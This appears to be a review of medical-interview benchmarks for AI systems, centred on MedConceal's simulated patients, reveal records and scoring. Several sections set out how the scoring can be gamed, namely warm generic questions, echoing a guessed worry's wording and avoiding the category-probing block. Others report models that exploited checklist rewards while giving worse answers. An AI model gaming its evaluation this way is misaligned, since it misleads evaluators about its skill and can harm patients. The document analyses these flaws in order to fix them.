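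| Dr Brook, who relies on the chart | Reports cost: right | Reports cost: wrong | No |

Dr Brook gets half of the single cases right but fails the pair. Someone choosing at random between the two possible concerns would pass a quarter of such pairs. Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues used the same idea with actors whose hints pointed to a real problem only in some versions of a case.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of diagnostic cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an ordinary case and a "trap" case, in which a language model replaced the few details that decide between two diagnoses and left the rest alone. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%. The main measure, the *Bias Trap Rate*, is the fraction of correctly diagnosed ordinary cases for which the model repeats the same diagnosis on the trap case.

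Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems and found high rates even among leading models that did well on the ordinary cases. *MedEinst* gives the model the decisive details in both texts, so this is a failure to use evidence. A paired test of hidden concerns would put those details in the patient's profile, and the model would have to ask for them. Someone would also have to write a plausible second concern for each chart, and unlike *MedConceal*'s concerns, it would not be supported by a real thread.

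Han and colleagues report none of the three controls. They had Claude write new reports on the clinicians' interviews, but they kept each interview paired with its own patient's chart. MBNR, which was 0.54 for GPT-5.2, is only an indirect substitute for the controls, because it depends on the reveal record and can also count findings based on hints in the dialogue.

Other 2026 benchmarks include parts of these controls for other tasks. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests whether a patient who insists on a particular diagnosis can sway the model. The model ranks five diagnoses from the case description before the patient speaks, and again after each turn, so the first ranking is also a chart-only baseline. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) tests the diagnosis of mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults using 303 forum threads, and compares a system that asks questions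 with models that answer from the opening post.

One of the AI agents that Zhu and colleagues tested diagnosed 20.7% of cases correctly when it could order blood and urine tests and received the real results, and 19.6% when it received no results. Without the second figure, readers might have credited the agent with interpreting tests that it barely used.

### Should a correct guess earn credit?

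One view is that a correct inference helps the patient no matter how the clinician reached it. Ravenda and colleagues give credit for partly correct diagnoses on similar grounds, since even an inexact diagnosis can send a patient to the right specialist. The opposing view is that an inference is only a hypothesis until the patient confirms it, so it should not be scored as something the clinician knows.

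In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) take the stricter view. Their benchmark, *MedEVM*, reveals the facts of 1,050 cases one at a time. After each fact, a model either waits or chooses from ten diagnoses. Three language models had already marked the point at which the facts first rule out every diagnosis but one. Answering before that point counts as an error of timing, even if the answer is right.

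Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases and was right in 10.9%, about the same as picking one of the ten at random. When Feng and colleagues made models wait until the marked point, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points in the cases where the models had originally answered too early. More evidence would be expected to help, and a real clinician has nobody to tell her when she has enough. Still, a score that gives credit for lucky guesses also rewards answering too early, which usually produces wrong answers.

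Even an inference based on the patient's words can differ from what the patient would say if asked. In *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (2026), a language model estimated patients' answers to a symptom questionnaire from their appointment transcripts. Reviewers checked 120 items and found that the transcripts supported every score the model had given and every decision not to give one. Yet the model's scores agreed only moderately with the patients' own answers (weighted kappa 0.467).

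The two views differ more over unusual cases than common ones. Suppose seven in ten patients with Mr Hale's chart worry about the cost of their tablets. If Dr Brook assumes they all do and prescribes a cheaper equivalent, she may help those seven and the other three probably lose little, so giving her credit seems reasonable.

The Mr Hale who fears fainting is one of the other three. He won't take the cheaper tablets, though Dr Brook may believe she has solved the problem. She could have found out which man she was treating by asking one question, but she used the same reasoning for both. Giving her credit for the man with money worries would reward her because such worries are common, not because she learned anything about him.

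The strict view, which counts only disclosures, can also fail to credit good care. A third Mr Hale can't afford his tablets but is too proud to admit it. When Dr Amin asks, he says money isn't a problem. She doubts him and prescribes the cheapest equivalent. That may be the best care available to him, but she scores no higher than a doctor who never thought about cost.

A score of elicitation should still use the strict view, because a guess doesn't show that the clinician can draw anything out. Good judgement should also be scored, but separately. Some psychiatric benchmarks already separate what the patient said from what someone inferred. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychologists read 101 interviews and could decline to name a likely diagnosis if the transcript didn't support one. The judge in *Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical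 Field Recovery* (2026) has to supply a quotation for each piece of information it credits. Reviewers then separately count any information that the system attributed to the patient but that isn't in the transcript.

*MedConceal*'s form could make the same distinction by asking clinicians to mark each finding as "the patient told me" or "I suspect". Dr Brook could then mark her concern about cost as a suspicion and earn credit for it as one. Marking it as something Mr Hale had told her would be an error of commission, as it would be in a medical student's notes.

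## How accurate is the record of what was revealed, and can it be gamed?

An evaluator needs an accurate record of what the patient revealed to tell elicitation from guessing. In *MedConceal*, either the record or the matcher is often wrong. The matcher should accept a finding only if the patient's own words support it, but in 54% of GPT-5.2's eight-turn interviews (162 of 300), it accepted at least one finding that had no recorded reveal.

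### Three ways to get a match without a reveal

Suppose Mr Hale is one of those 162 patients, and GPT-5.2 correctly reported that he can't afford his tablets. The table gives three possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened in the interview | Did GPT-5.2 guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient matcher | Mr Hale never mentioned money, but the matcher accepted the finding anyway | Yes |
| Leak | Mr Hale mentioned money when GPT-5.2 asked about headaches, before the simulator had unlocked the worry | No, but it did not draw the worry out either |
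| Missed reveal | GPT-5.2 asked how he was managing with the tablets and he mentioned money, but the simulator scored the question too low to unlock the worry | No, it elicited the worry |

MBNR counts all of these interviews the same way, so it measures guessing only if the matcher was lenient. It penalises a system that listened to what the patient volunteered after a leak, and one that did the same as Dr Amin after a missed reveal. Leaks and missed reveals can both go unrecorded because the simulator updates the record from the clinician's turns and ignores the patient's replies.

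To settle the matter, a reader would search the transcripts for the sentence in which the patient states each concern that the matcher accepted as found. If the patient never states it, the matcher was lenient. Otherwise, the question before that sentence should indicate whether the clinician drew the concern out. Before opening the patient's profile, readers should mark everything the patient discloses, so that knowing the hidden concerns doesn't influence them. A random sample of 50 of the 162 interviews would be enough to estimate the share of lenient matches to within about 14 percentage points.

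Other checks would take less work. The matcher could quote the patient's sentence for every match, and a program could confirm that the sentence is in the transcript. This would expose matches based on sentences the patient never said, but not matches based on real sentences that are too vague to support them, such as "it has been a difficult spring". A chart-only run would measure the matcher's errors on their own. Han and colleagues have not published any of these checks.

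### What GPT-5.2's patients talked about

One of the benchmark's measures of conversational style gives indirect evidence of how accurate the reveal record is. A language-model judge read each interview and counted how many of five kinds of value the patient had explicitly expressed: control over decisions, safety, trust and respect, family responsibilities, and practical burdens such as cost. The table compares this count with the reveal record for the interviews of about eight turns.

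| Interviewer | Reveal rate | MBNR | Kinds of value expressed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.558 | 0.227 | 2.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.522 | 0.270 | 2.35 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.520 | 0.003 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.431 | 0.057 | 1.89 |
| Doctor-R1 | 0.348 | 0.397 | 2.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.247 | 0.540 | 2.54 |

According to the record, GPT-5.2's patients revealed less than half as many of their concerns as Claude's did, but they expressed more kinds of value. Of the five AI systems, GPT-5.2 and Doctor-R1 had the lowest reveal rates and the highest MBNR, and their patients expressed the most kinds of value.

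This pattern suggests that some of GPT-5.2's patients talked about their worries but the record stayed blank. It is far from proof, because a patient can express a value without disclosing a concern, for example by asking whether a drug is safe. The judge may also have read too much into what patients said. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that all 162 interviews contain guesses.

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* describes unprompted oversharing as a documented problem with patients played by language models. These patients can also invent details. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, one mentioned drinking wine occasionally although its profile listed no alcohol.

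Some designers check each reply to prevent this. *ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient for diagnostic interviews that has access only to what a patient could report. A self-check revises or rejects anything unsupported or premature before the doctor model receives the reply. The simulator then records what the patient validly revealed, so a disclosure the doctor didn't ask for can still enter the record.

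*PsyInterviewee* (2026), which simulates mental health interviews, uses a separate audit to compare each finished reply with the patient's profile. The audit's instructions limit it to clinical facts and exclude the patient's behaviour in the interaction. It should therefore catch the invented wine, but it might not flag a true worry that the patient revealed too early.

*MedConceal* could use a similar check without changing the simulator. After each reply, a model would list any gold concerns the patient had just stated, and an evaluator would compare the list with the record. A concern on the list but not in the record would be a leak or a missed reveal. If a concern was matched but appeared in neither the list nor the record, that would suggest the matcher is too lenient.

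### The blind audit

Han and colleagues tested the record against human judgement. They took 160 single turns from the clinicians' interviews, 80 to check whether the turn revealed a concern and 80 to check whether it addressed one. An annotator saw the surrounding dialogue but not how the record had classified the turn.

| Judgement | Turns | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed or not | 80 | 0.863 | 0.725 |
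| Addressed or not | 80 | 0.887 | 0.775 |

The researchers chose the turns so that half were marked "yes" in the record and half "no". Agreement by chance is therefore 0.5, and kappa for reveals is (0.863 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.725. This is good agreement for a judgement of this kind, similar to what trained coders achieved with 4C. But with only 80 turns, the true kappa could plausibly be between about 0.57 and 0.88.

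The annotator disagreed with the record on 11 of the 80 reveal judgements. The published results don't include the direction of these disagreements, which matters for the MBNR puzzle. If they split evenly between missed reveals and wrongly recorded ones, the record missed a reveal in about one in seven of the turns it marked "no". At that rate, if errors were independent, it would miss at least one reveal in 69% of eight-turn interviews. If only one of the 11 was a missed reveal, the figure would be 18%.

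The annotator also read 24 complete dialogues and marked the turn where the first reveal happened. That turn matched the record exactly in 20 dialogues and to within one turn in 22. This suggests the lower end of the range, because a record that often omitted reveals would usually have placed the first one too late. However, a difference in turns can be calculated only if the annotator and the record both list a reveal, so the 24 dialogues probably include few or none of the ones MBNR flags, where the record lists no reveal.

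The study had one annotator, so it couldn't measure how often two people would agree on what counts as a reveal. The single turns all came from human interviews, and GPT-5.2's turns were about twice as long as the clinicians'. Longer turns may be harder to score, so the record may be less accurate for GPT-5.2.

The simulated patient may also behave differently with different interviewers. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests AI systems that explain discharge instructions to the same simulated patient. The patient admitted to being an AI most often when talking to GPT-5.5, in 7.6% of completed sessions. The researchers attribute these admissions to each system's dialogue. An audit of GPT-5.2's interviews would therefore help more with the puzzle than a larger audit of the clinicians' interviews.

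### Changing the simulator's settings

Even an accurate record depends on how guarded the designers make the patient. Han and colleagues tested this by rerunning all 300 interviews with two systems, Doctor-R1 and Qwen-3.5-9B, and changing one setting at a time. They also replaced gpt-5-mini, the model that scores the clinician's turns, with Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives coarse F1 (categories only) for the first task and the success rate for the second.

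| Change | Coarse F1, Doctor-R1 | Coarse F1, Qwen | Success, Doctor-R1 | Success, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main run) | 0.670 | 0.225 | 0.150 | 0.030 |
| Reveal threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.638 | 0.536 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Reveal smoothing from 0.65 to 0.55 | 0.634 | 0.572 | – | – |
| Address threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 | – | – | 0.073 | 0.037 |
| Address smoothing from 0.70 to 0.60 | – | – | 0.067 | 0.057 |
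| No adjustment for category of concern | 0.616 | 0.570 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the turns | 0.619 | 0.560 | 0.103 | 0.077 |

Doctor-R1 is ahead in every row except one, where both success rates are below 2%. The researchers conclude that the ranking of the two systems is mostly robust, but acknowledge that the size of the intervention scores depends on the simulator's design.

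Qwen's coarse F1 in the main run looks wrong, though, because it was 0.225 there and between 0.536 and 0.572 in every alternative. A higher threshold makes the patient more guarded, while less smoothing lets evidence build up faster, so these changes should not all have more than doubled Qwen's score. Qwen submitted very few findings in the main run and may have submitted a normal number in the reruns, perhaps because the software or prompts differed.

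Lowering the address threshold should make it easier to succeed, but Doctor-R1's successes fell from 45 cases to 22. Rerunning the main configuration unchanged would show how much the scores vary from run to run, but the published tests don't include such a run.

Doctor-R1 led Qwen by 0.445 in the main run and by 0.046 to 0.102 in the alternatives. Doctor-R1 is therefore probably better at naming categories, but by no more than about a quarter of the published margin. When Haiku scores the turns, Doctor-R1's lead in success rate is 0.026, or about eight cases, which could be due to chance.

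Coarse F1 also limits what these tests can establish about elicitation, because it does not measure disclosure. Raising the reveal threshold to 0.25 lowered Doctor-R1's reveal rate from 0.348 to 0.156, but its coarse F1 fell by only 0.032. Qwen's reveal rate fell from 0.431 to 0.250, while its coarse F1 rose. Qwen has the higher reveal rate at both thresholds, so the ranking of the two systems depends on the measure.

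Absolute reveal rates mean little outside the configuration that produced them. The small change in threshold moved Doctor-R1's rate by 0.192, more than five times the gap between the clinicians and Claude. The clinicians' 0.558 therefore can't be read as the share of hidden concerns that doctors uncover in practice. MBNR must also depend on the threshold, because a more guarded patient leaves more interviews without a recorded reveal, but the published reruns don't report MBNR.

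The clinicians could not repeat their interviews, so Han and colleagues recalculated the record from the existing transcripts at several thresholds. Every interviewer's reveal rate fell as the threshold rose, but the clinicians' rate had fallen least at the highest threshold, which represents the most guarded patient. This supports the clinicians' small lead, although a more guarded patient would also have given different replies and changed the course of the interviews.

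More systems would make a better test of rankings. Shin and colleagues tested five doctor models twice, each time using a different model to play the patient and judge the interview. The doctor models ranked in the same order for question quality both times, but for the evidence behind the final diagnosis, GPT 5.4 came first in one setting and Claude Sonnet 5 in the other.

### Asking by category

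An interviewer who knows the four categories of concern could ask about each by name. Asking "Do you have any financial or insurance-related concerns?" might get the patient to reveal a worry about cost, but it takes no skill or tact. *MedConceal* therefore gives no credit for a turn that the scoring model classifies as *category probing*, which means using the benchmark's own labels to ask about concerns.

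The published rates of category probing are for the intervention task, where it made up 1.8% of the clinicians' turns. In eight-turn interviews, four of the AI systems had rates between 0.4% and 1.6%, but Qwen's was 41.7%. With up to 20 turns, Qwen's rate was 0.6%. More turns alone would not normally change a model's style so much, so this is another sign that Qwen's eight-turn run differed in some way.

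The block could deny credit for a useful question. Some patients keep quiet only because nobody asks, and "Do you have any worries about cost or insurance?" is a sensible question for them, but the scoring model might classify it as category probing. The rate was 1.8%, so this can't have affected the clinicians much.

The block is also easy to avoid. An interviewer could cover all four categories without using their labels by asking Mr Hale whether money is tight, what frightens him about his blood pressure, what he has read about the tablets and whether anything is unclear. These questions also make a reasonable interview, so blocking them would penalize good doctors.

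### Warm questions that open everything

The reveal formula leaves a larger opening. Because only word overlap depends on the particular concern, a warm, open question adds evidence for every hidden concern at once. Suppose a doctor keeps saying "That sounds hard, tell me more", and each turn earns the same score p for all of a patient's concerns. With the smoothing value of 0.65, the evidence after n turns is:

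E = p × (1 − 0.65ⁿ)

At a threshold of 0.20, the number of turns needed depends on p:

| Score for each turn | Turns until every concern opens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.21 | 8 |
| 0.20 or less | Never |

The doctor doesn't need to know what the concerns are. In practice, the category weights and the optional tighter thresholds would keep the concerns from all unlocking at once.

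In published results, Qwen got a perfect empathy rating of 2.0 out of 2 in its longer interviews and opened nearly every concern, but correctly reported very few of them. OpenBioLLM opened just as many with an empathy rating of only 1.34, so warmth is not essential. It asked the highest share of open questions in its first five turns, which may have had the same effect as warmth.

The best reveal rates in the longer interviews were also similar across all four categories, from 0.92 to 0.96. If different kinds of concern needed different handling, some should have been harder to elicit. But small models also write poor reports, and a patient questioned for nearly 20 turns has many chances to disclose something. The fitted weights would help distinguish these explanations.

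A designer could close this loophole by having a model judge separately, for each concern, whether the question in each turn is relevant to it. Mr Hale might then answer "tell me more" by talking about his father's stroke, but not reveal his worry about cost until someone asked about the tablets or the job.

### Naming a guessed worry

Word overlap can also be gamed, because interviewers score higher when they use the words in a concern's description. Dr Brook suspects a money problem from the chart. If she asks Mr Hale whether he can afford his medication, she is likely to use some of the same words as his profile.

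The weights in this example are invented. Suppose her question would score 0.20 without any overlap, which is just too low for her evidence ever to cross the threshold of 0.20. In the logistic formula, that score corresponds to a total of about −1.4. If half of the words overlap and the weight on overlap is 2, the total rises by 1 to −0.4, and the score becomes 0.40. Her evidence is then 0.14 after one such question and 0.23 after two, which is enough to open the concern.

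The record now lists a guess from the chart as a revealed concern. If Dr Brook reports it, process-grounded matching gives her full credit, and MBNR does not flag the interview. The record would be the same even if Mr Hale had answered "no".

A wrong guess does the clinician little harm. If she asks about side effects and the patient isn't worried about them, her general signals still add evidence for his other concerns. She could work through the most likely worries for a man of his age with his illness, as long as the scoring model didn't classify her questions as a checklist.

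### When is it good practice to offer a guess?

Doctors often suggest what might be wrong, which can help a patient who finds it hard to begin. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, one clinician commented that the patient could not fight their way out of the numbness. The patient disclosed more after this comment than after the question before it. Of the clinicians' messages, 9% contained no question, while every message from the language model contained one.

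A suggestion works best when the patient can easily reject it. Dr Brook might ask whether the tablets are hard to afford, as some people find, or whether something else makes them hard to take. If she instead says "You're skipping them because of the money, aren't you?", a tired or polite patient may agree just to end the matter. Both versions share many words with the profile, so word overlap hardly distinguishes them, but the signal for leaving the patient room to answer might.

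Details the patient adds are better evidence than a bare "yes". If Mr Hale replies that he takes the tablets every other day until he can buy a new box, he has told Dr Brook something that her question did not contain. A scorer could require such a detail for full credit. This would be unfair to patients who confirm a true worry in one word, but the doctor could follow up by asking what it has been like.

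An evaluator should also test whether the simulated patient agrees too readily. The second Mr Hale, who can afford his tablets but fears fainting at the wheel, should reject the suggestion about money. If he often says "yes", his agreement is weak evidence in any interview. Evaluators could publish the rate of false agreement next to the reveal rate.

### How Doctor-R1 learned to interview

Gaming matters more when developers train a system on a score, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. None of the systems in the published *MedConceal* results were trained on its reveal record. Doctor-R1 was trained on simulated consultations, though, and its behaviour reflects what its developers rewarded.

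Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor-R1*, trained the system on 100,000 simulated dialogues of up to ten turns. They started from the small model Qwen3-8B and used separate copies of the same model to play the patient and to judge the doctor. The judge scored each of the doctor's turns from −5 to 5 on eight qualities. A negative score for safety, reasoning or medical accuracy brought a fixed penalty. Otherwise the reward was a weighted average, with these weights:

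| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety, reasoning, medical accuracy | 1.0 each |
| Information gathering | 0.8 |
| Completeness, faithfulness to the expert answer | 0.7 each |
| Empathy, humility | 0.5 each |

At the end, the doctor earned 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The reward did not depend on whether the patient had disclosed a hidden worry.

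The weights add up to 6.2. A response that offers a kind and correct plan but gathers no information could score 5 on seven qualities and 0 on information gathering, for a reward of 5.4 ÷ 6.2, or 0.87 out of 1. "Completeness" also rewards clear next steps on every turn. The reward therefore did little to discourage Doctor-R1 from offering a plan before asking what was worrying the patient.

On MAQuE, a separate benchmark of medical questioning, training raised Doctor-R1's empathy score from 43.2 to 93.8, but its score for how much its questions covered rose only from 33.5 to 38.5. In the 65 cases of *MedConceal*'s intervention task where the clinicians succeeded and Doctor-R1 failed, 89.4% of the model's turns offered reassurance or plans and 0.8% probed for concerns, or about one probe in every six or seven interviews.

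Doctor-R1 appears to have learned the behavior its reward favored. The link between its reward and its behavior is uncertain, because it probed more than the clinicians did in the 65 cases where only it succeeded. Lai and colleagues describe the judge as a proxy for human expertise, not a replacement.

### Rewards that systems have exploited

In several 2026 experiments, medical models raised their reward in ways that did not help the patient. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model to answer health questions by awarding points for each item on a checklist. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

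The researchers then edited answers from the untrained model to find out what changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while a paraphrase raised it by about one. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Although the model was answering questions rather than interviewing patients, the reward for naming an item is much like *MedConceal*'s reward for using the words of a concern.

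To address this, they grouped related items and awarded points only if the answer satisfied the whole group. This raised the physician-criteria score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. For hidden concerns, a group could consist of a relevant question, a statement of the worry in the patient's own words and a correct finding, so Dr Brook would earn nothing for a correct finding alone.

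Scoring also needs to deduct points for wrong guesses. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compared a reward that only gave points for correct content with one that also deducted points for incorrect content. The models trained without the deduction earned higher rewards but did worse on medical tests (49.26 against 51.51). The researchers suspect that longer answers earned points by happening to include items on the scoring list, even when some of the added content was unsupported.

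Vague answers can also earn undeserved credit from a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models added rare diseases to every case and gave broad diagnoses that the judge tended to accept. The researchers then compared each answer with closely related but wrong diagnoses, and penalized it as too vague if it also matched most of them. The same method could catch "worried about his health and treatment", which would match almost any patient's concerns.

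*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) provides the closest evidence on questioning. It used artificial cases with fixed answers and a known penalty for each question. Depending on the reward, agents acted too early or asked unnecessary questions. Average scores could also improve while results on rare, serious cases got worse. The environments are too simple to predict how a system would treat patients, but a rising average reveal rate could hide a similar decline on rare, serious cases.

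Training in simulation can produce skills that also work with people, rather than tricks that fail with them. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 57,000 simulated cases, some designed to test whether it could uncover hidden information. In one case, a patient with swollen lips says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks for its name. Clinicians who did not know which system was which preferred the trained model in 87.6% of 97 comparisons. However, a case like the one with swollen lips rewards a precise question and requires no tact.

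Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing elicitation in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. After training a model on simulated patients, they had 32 psychiatrists play the patients. The psychiatrists decided turn by turn whether the model had built enough rapport and asked a precise enough question for them to reveal each important fact. A separate panel of psychiatrists rated the trained model above the original in 46 of 60 pairs of interviews, so its improvement did not depend on a flaw in the simulator's rules for revealing facts.

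The trained model took far longer, with a median of 60 turns compared with 8. Rewarding thoroughness without penalizing use of the patient's time would encourage such long interviews. The panel also checked for invented details, including symptoms the model recorded as confirmed or denied when nobody had discussed them. They found invented details in one of the trained model's 60 interviews and five of the original's, too few to show that training reduced them.

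## Do simulated patients disclose as real patients do?

Even a perfect reveal record would describe only the simulated patient. If real people with Mr Hale's worry disclose it later than he does, or in response to different questions, a clinician who does well with him may do badly with real patients. *MedConceal*'s patients could differ from real ones in what they hide and when they disclose it.

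### Where the concerns come from

*MedConceal*'s concerns come from Reddit posts, and nobody asked the posters whether they had kept those concerns from their own doctors. Someone who told Reddit that she couldn't afford a scan may have told her doctor too. Han and colleagues argue that people are franker when anonymous, and point out that every concern is based on something a patient wrote rather than something a clinician imagined. Clinicians also checked that the resulting cases were plausible.

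An evaluator could check part of this from the excerpts stored with each concern, which should show whether the poster mentioned it at the start or only after a doctor asked. Posters volunteered the concerns in their opening posts, at least to strangers. Concerns that came out only under questioning are more likely to have been hidden, although the poster may simply not have thought of them earlier.

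The choice of threads also favours people who keep replying. Because the researchers kept only long exchanges, a poster who stopped replying after the first awkward question is not in the benchmark. They acknowledge that r/AskDocs users choose to post, can describe their situation online and mostly write in English. They add that the benchmark underrepresents urgent cases and people with limited internet access, limited English or very low health literacy. This is a particular problem for the "communication barriers" category, because people who struggle to explain themselves in English are among the least likely to post.

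The simulated patients also have more to hide than typical real patients do. Each has more than one hidden concern, and a language model rated the primary concern as moderately or highly severe in 294 of the 300 cases. Some real patients say everything they came to say, as four of the 35 in Barry and colleagues' study did. *MedConceal* has no such patients, so it can't show how often a clinician would report a hidden concern in someone who has none.

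The threads don't show when patients disclose a concern, and no part of the reveal rule is based on observing patients decide whether to speak. The rule also treats a sentence the same way whether a doctor or an AI system wrote it, but real patients may not. In the experiments described earlier, people told a chatbot less than they would have told a doctor. But *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) points out that the wish to be liked by the doctor, or to be a "good patient", matters less in a conversation with a language model. A patient who hides a disagreement to please his doctor might therefore admit it to a chatbot.

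The human clinicians knew that the patient was an AI, so some may have tried less hard to be tactful. Han and colleagues did not have these clinicians interview standardised patients for comparison. They describe the simulator as a controlled way to compare humans and models, not as evidence that real patients behave as it does.

In their intervention task, the interviewer succeeds only by guiding the patient to one plan taken from the original thread. If a patient who is short of money agrees to go to an urgent-care clinic instead of an emergency department, the interviewer can fail even though the patient accepted sensible care.

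### Patients who say too much

Mohta and colleagues name oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems with patients played by language models. Oversharing inflates poor interviewers' scores, because Dr Brook then learns as much as Dr Amin.

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* measured how common oversharing is. Two psychology experts interviewed two simulated versions of each of 30 psychiatric patients, without knowing which version they were interviewing. In the plain version, the model received the clinical case and an instruction to play the patient. In the other, it received a profile that labelled each fact as one to volunteer, mention when the topic came up, reveal only when asked directly, or withhold at first.

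| Experts' judgement | Plain version | Version with labelled facts |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive disclosure | 11 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Artificial expression | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Unsupported facts | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Overall authenticity (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 4.50 |

The labelled version also had a life story and a personality, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. The experts had no real patients for comparison, so they judged what was "excessive" by their own sense of how patients talk. Still, they found too much disclosure in more than a third of interviews with a simple instruction to play a patient, and in a tenth with the labelled version.

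*Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem. According to Mohta and colleagues, its simulated patients differ on six personality dimensions and release medical facts in response to repeated, targeted questions, but the doctor's behaviour doesn't change how willing they are to disclose. PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *New AI framework simulates realistic patient personalities for LLM testing*, reports that these patients were nearly as realistic as human actors and overshared much less than earlier simulated patients, but it gives no figures, so it is weak evidence for either claim.

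A simulated patient can also be too clear. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) found that replies from PatientSim, a widely used simulator, often contained enough detail for a diagnosis, whereas real patients tend to describe their symptoms vaguely. The researchers made some patients less specific, had articulate ones offer a self-diagnosis instead of describing symptoms, and let talkative ones obscure the gaps with irrelevant detail. Clinicians found the changed patients more realistic. A clinician has to work through such vagueness even when the patient is hiding nothing, and a benchmark of hidden concerns won't measure that work if its patients always express themselves clearly.

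Simulated patients also agree too readily that they have a symptom. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, the models answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of items, compared with 10% to 15% for the real respondents. The models reached the same totals by reporting nearly every symptom at a middling level. Across the questionnaires, two real respondents with the same total differed from each other 1.5 to 11 times as much as two simulated patients did.

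The fault carried over into interviews and changed the score of the system being tested. An AI assessor placed about a quarter of the simulated patients in the intended severity band when they were given only the severity of their illness, and about half when they were given a real person's symptom profile.

*MedConceal* gives each simulated patient a profile from a real thread, which is close to the remedy that worked there. But the profile lists only the worries the patient has, and a clinician will also ask about worries the patient doesn't have. If simulated patients say yes to those as readily as the models did on questionnaires, they will often confirm wrong guesses based on the chart.

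### Simulated patients beside people

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with human-played patients. The researchers took 21 transcripts (1,095 exchanges) in which people played patients with respiratory complaints. They gave the clinician's lines, one at a time, to ten language models playing the same patients.

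The people averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, at 11.8 and 13.2, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and the older Mixtral-8x7B 89.7. Every model used fewer interjections, such as "um" and "well", than the people. Every model's replies were also closer in meaning to the clinician's preceding line, scoring between 0.665 and 0.730 on one measure of similarity, compared with 0.597 for the people.

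That last difference could matter for hidden concerns, because a patient who sticks to the question gives the doctor fewer openings. Mr Hale's remark that it has been a difficult spring departs slightly from what the doctor asked and gives her something to follow up. However, part of the difference may come from length, because a full sentence that repeats the doctor's words will score as more similar than "yeah, a bit".

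The experiment can't show whether the models disclose as people do. The clinician's lines were fixed, so the experiment could not test whether a more tactful question would have drawn out more. The people in the comparison were also playing a part, and they may disclose more easily than real patients.

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 conversations between real patients and a health chatbot and found wide variation in how people communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator that separately sets a patient's clinical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, little better than chance.

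The researchers also used five patient personas to test how well four language models judged how urgent a case was. Across 1,164 cases graded by clinicians, how a patient communicated could significantly change a model's judgement. An evaluator who uses only cooperative, articulate patients would miss this effect.

Checking whether readers mistake a simulated patient for a real one is a weaker test for hidden concerns than for ordinary conversation, because readers can't see what the patient withheld. Ratings of single replies have the same weakness. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations and judged that a real patient could plausibly have said 93.8% of the replies. Mr Hale's line about buying a new box at the end of the month would sound plausible on the second turn, on the tenth or in answer to a rude question, but it would be realistic for him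 to disclose it in only some of those cases.

Clinicians who conduct the interview themselves may be harder to satisfy. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, four of the six interviewing clinicians rated the simulated patients as moderately realistic, one as slightly realistic and one as very realistic. One simulated patient described past psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others, a contradiction that someone reading only one transcript would miss.

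*PsyInterviewee* tests a closely related question, whether its simulated patients adapt to an interviewer "more like a real patient". It compares how 30 of them respond when the interviewer is neutral, comforting or pressing. Its patients scored 4.08 out of 5 for adapting, as rated by rules and one language-model judge, while the best of four rival simulators scored 3.73. However, no people took part, the only human data were average reply lengths from earlier interviews, and the gains were mostly in reply length. In one example, a rival simulator's patient gave nearly identical answers to a neutral interviewer and a supportive one, so Dr Amin's tact would not help her draw out such a patient's concerns.

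The most useful evidence would come from testing the same health chatbot with both real and simulated users. Bean and colleagues ran their medical scenarios with both, and the simulated results did not predict the failures they saw with real users. The real users had nothing to hide, so the mismatch arose even without reluctance to disclose.

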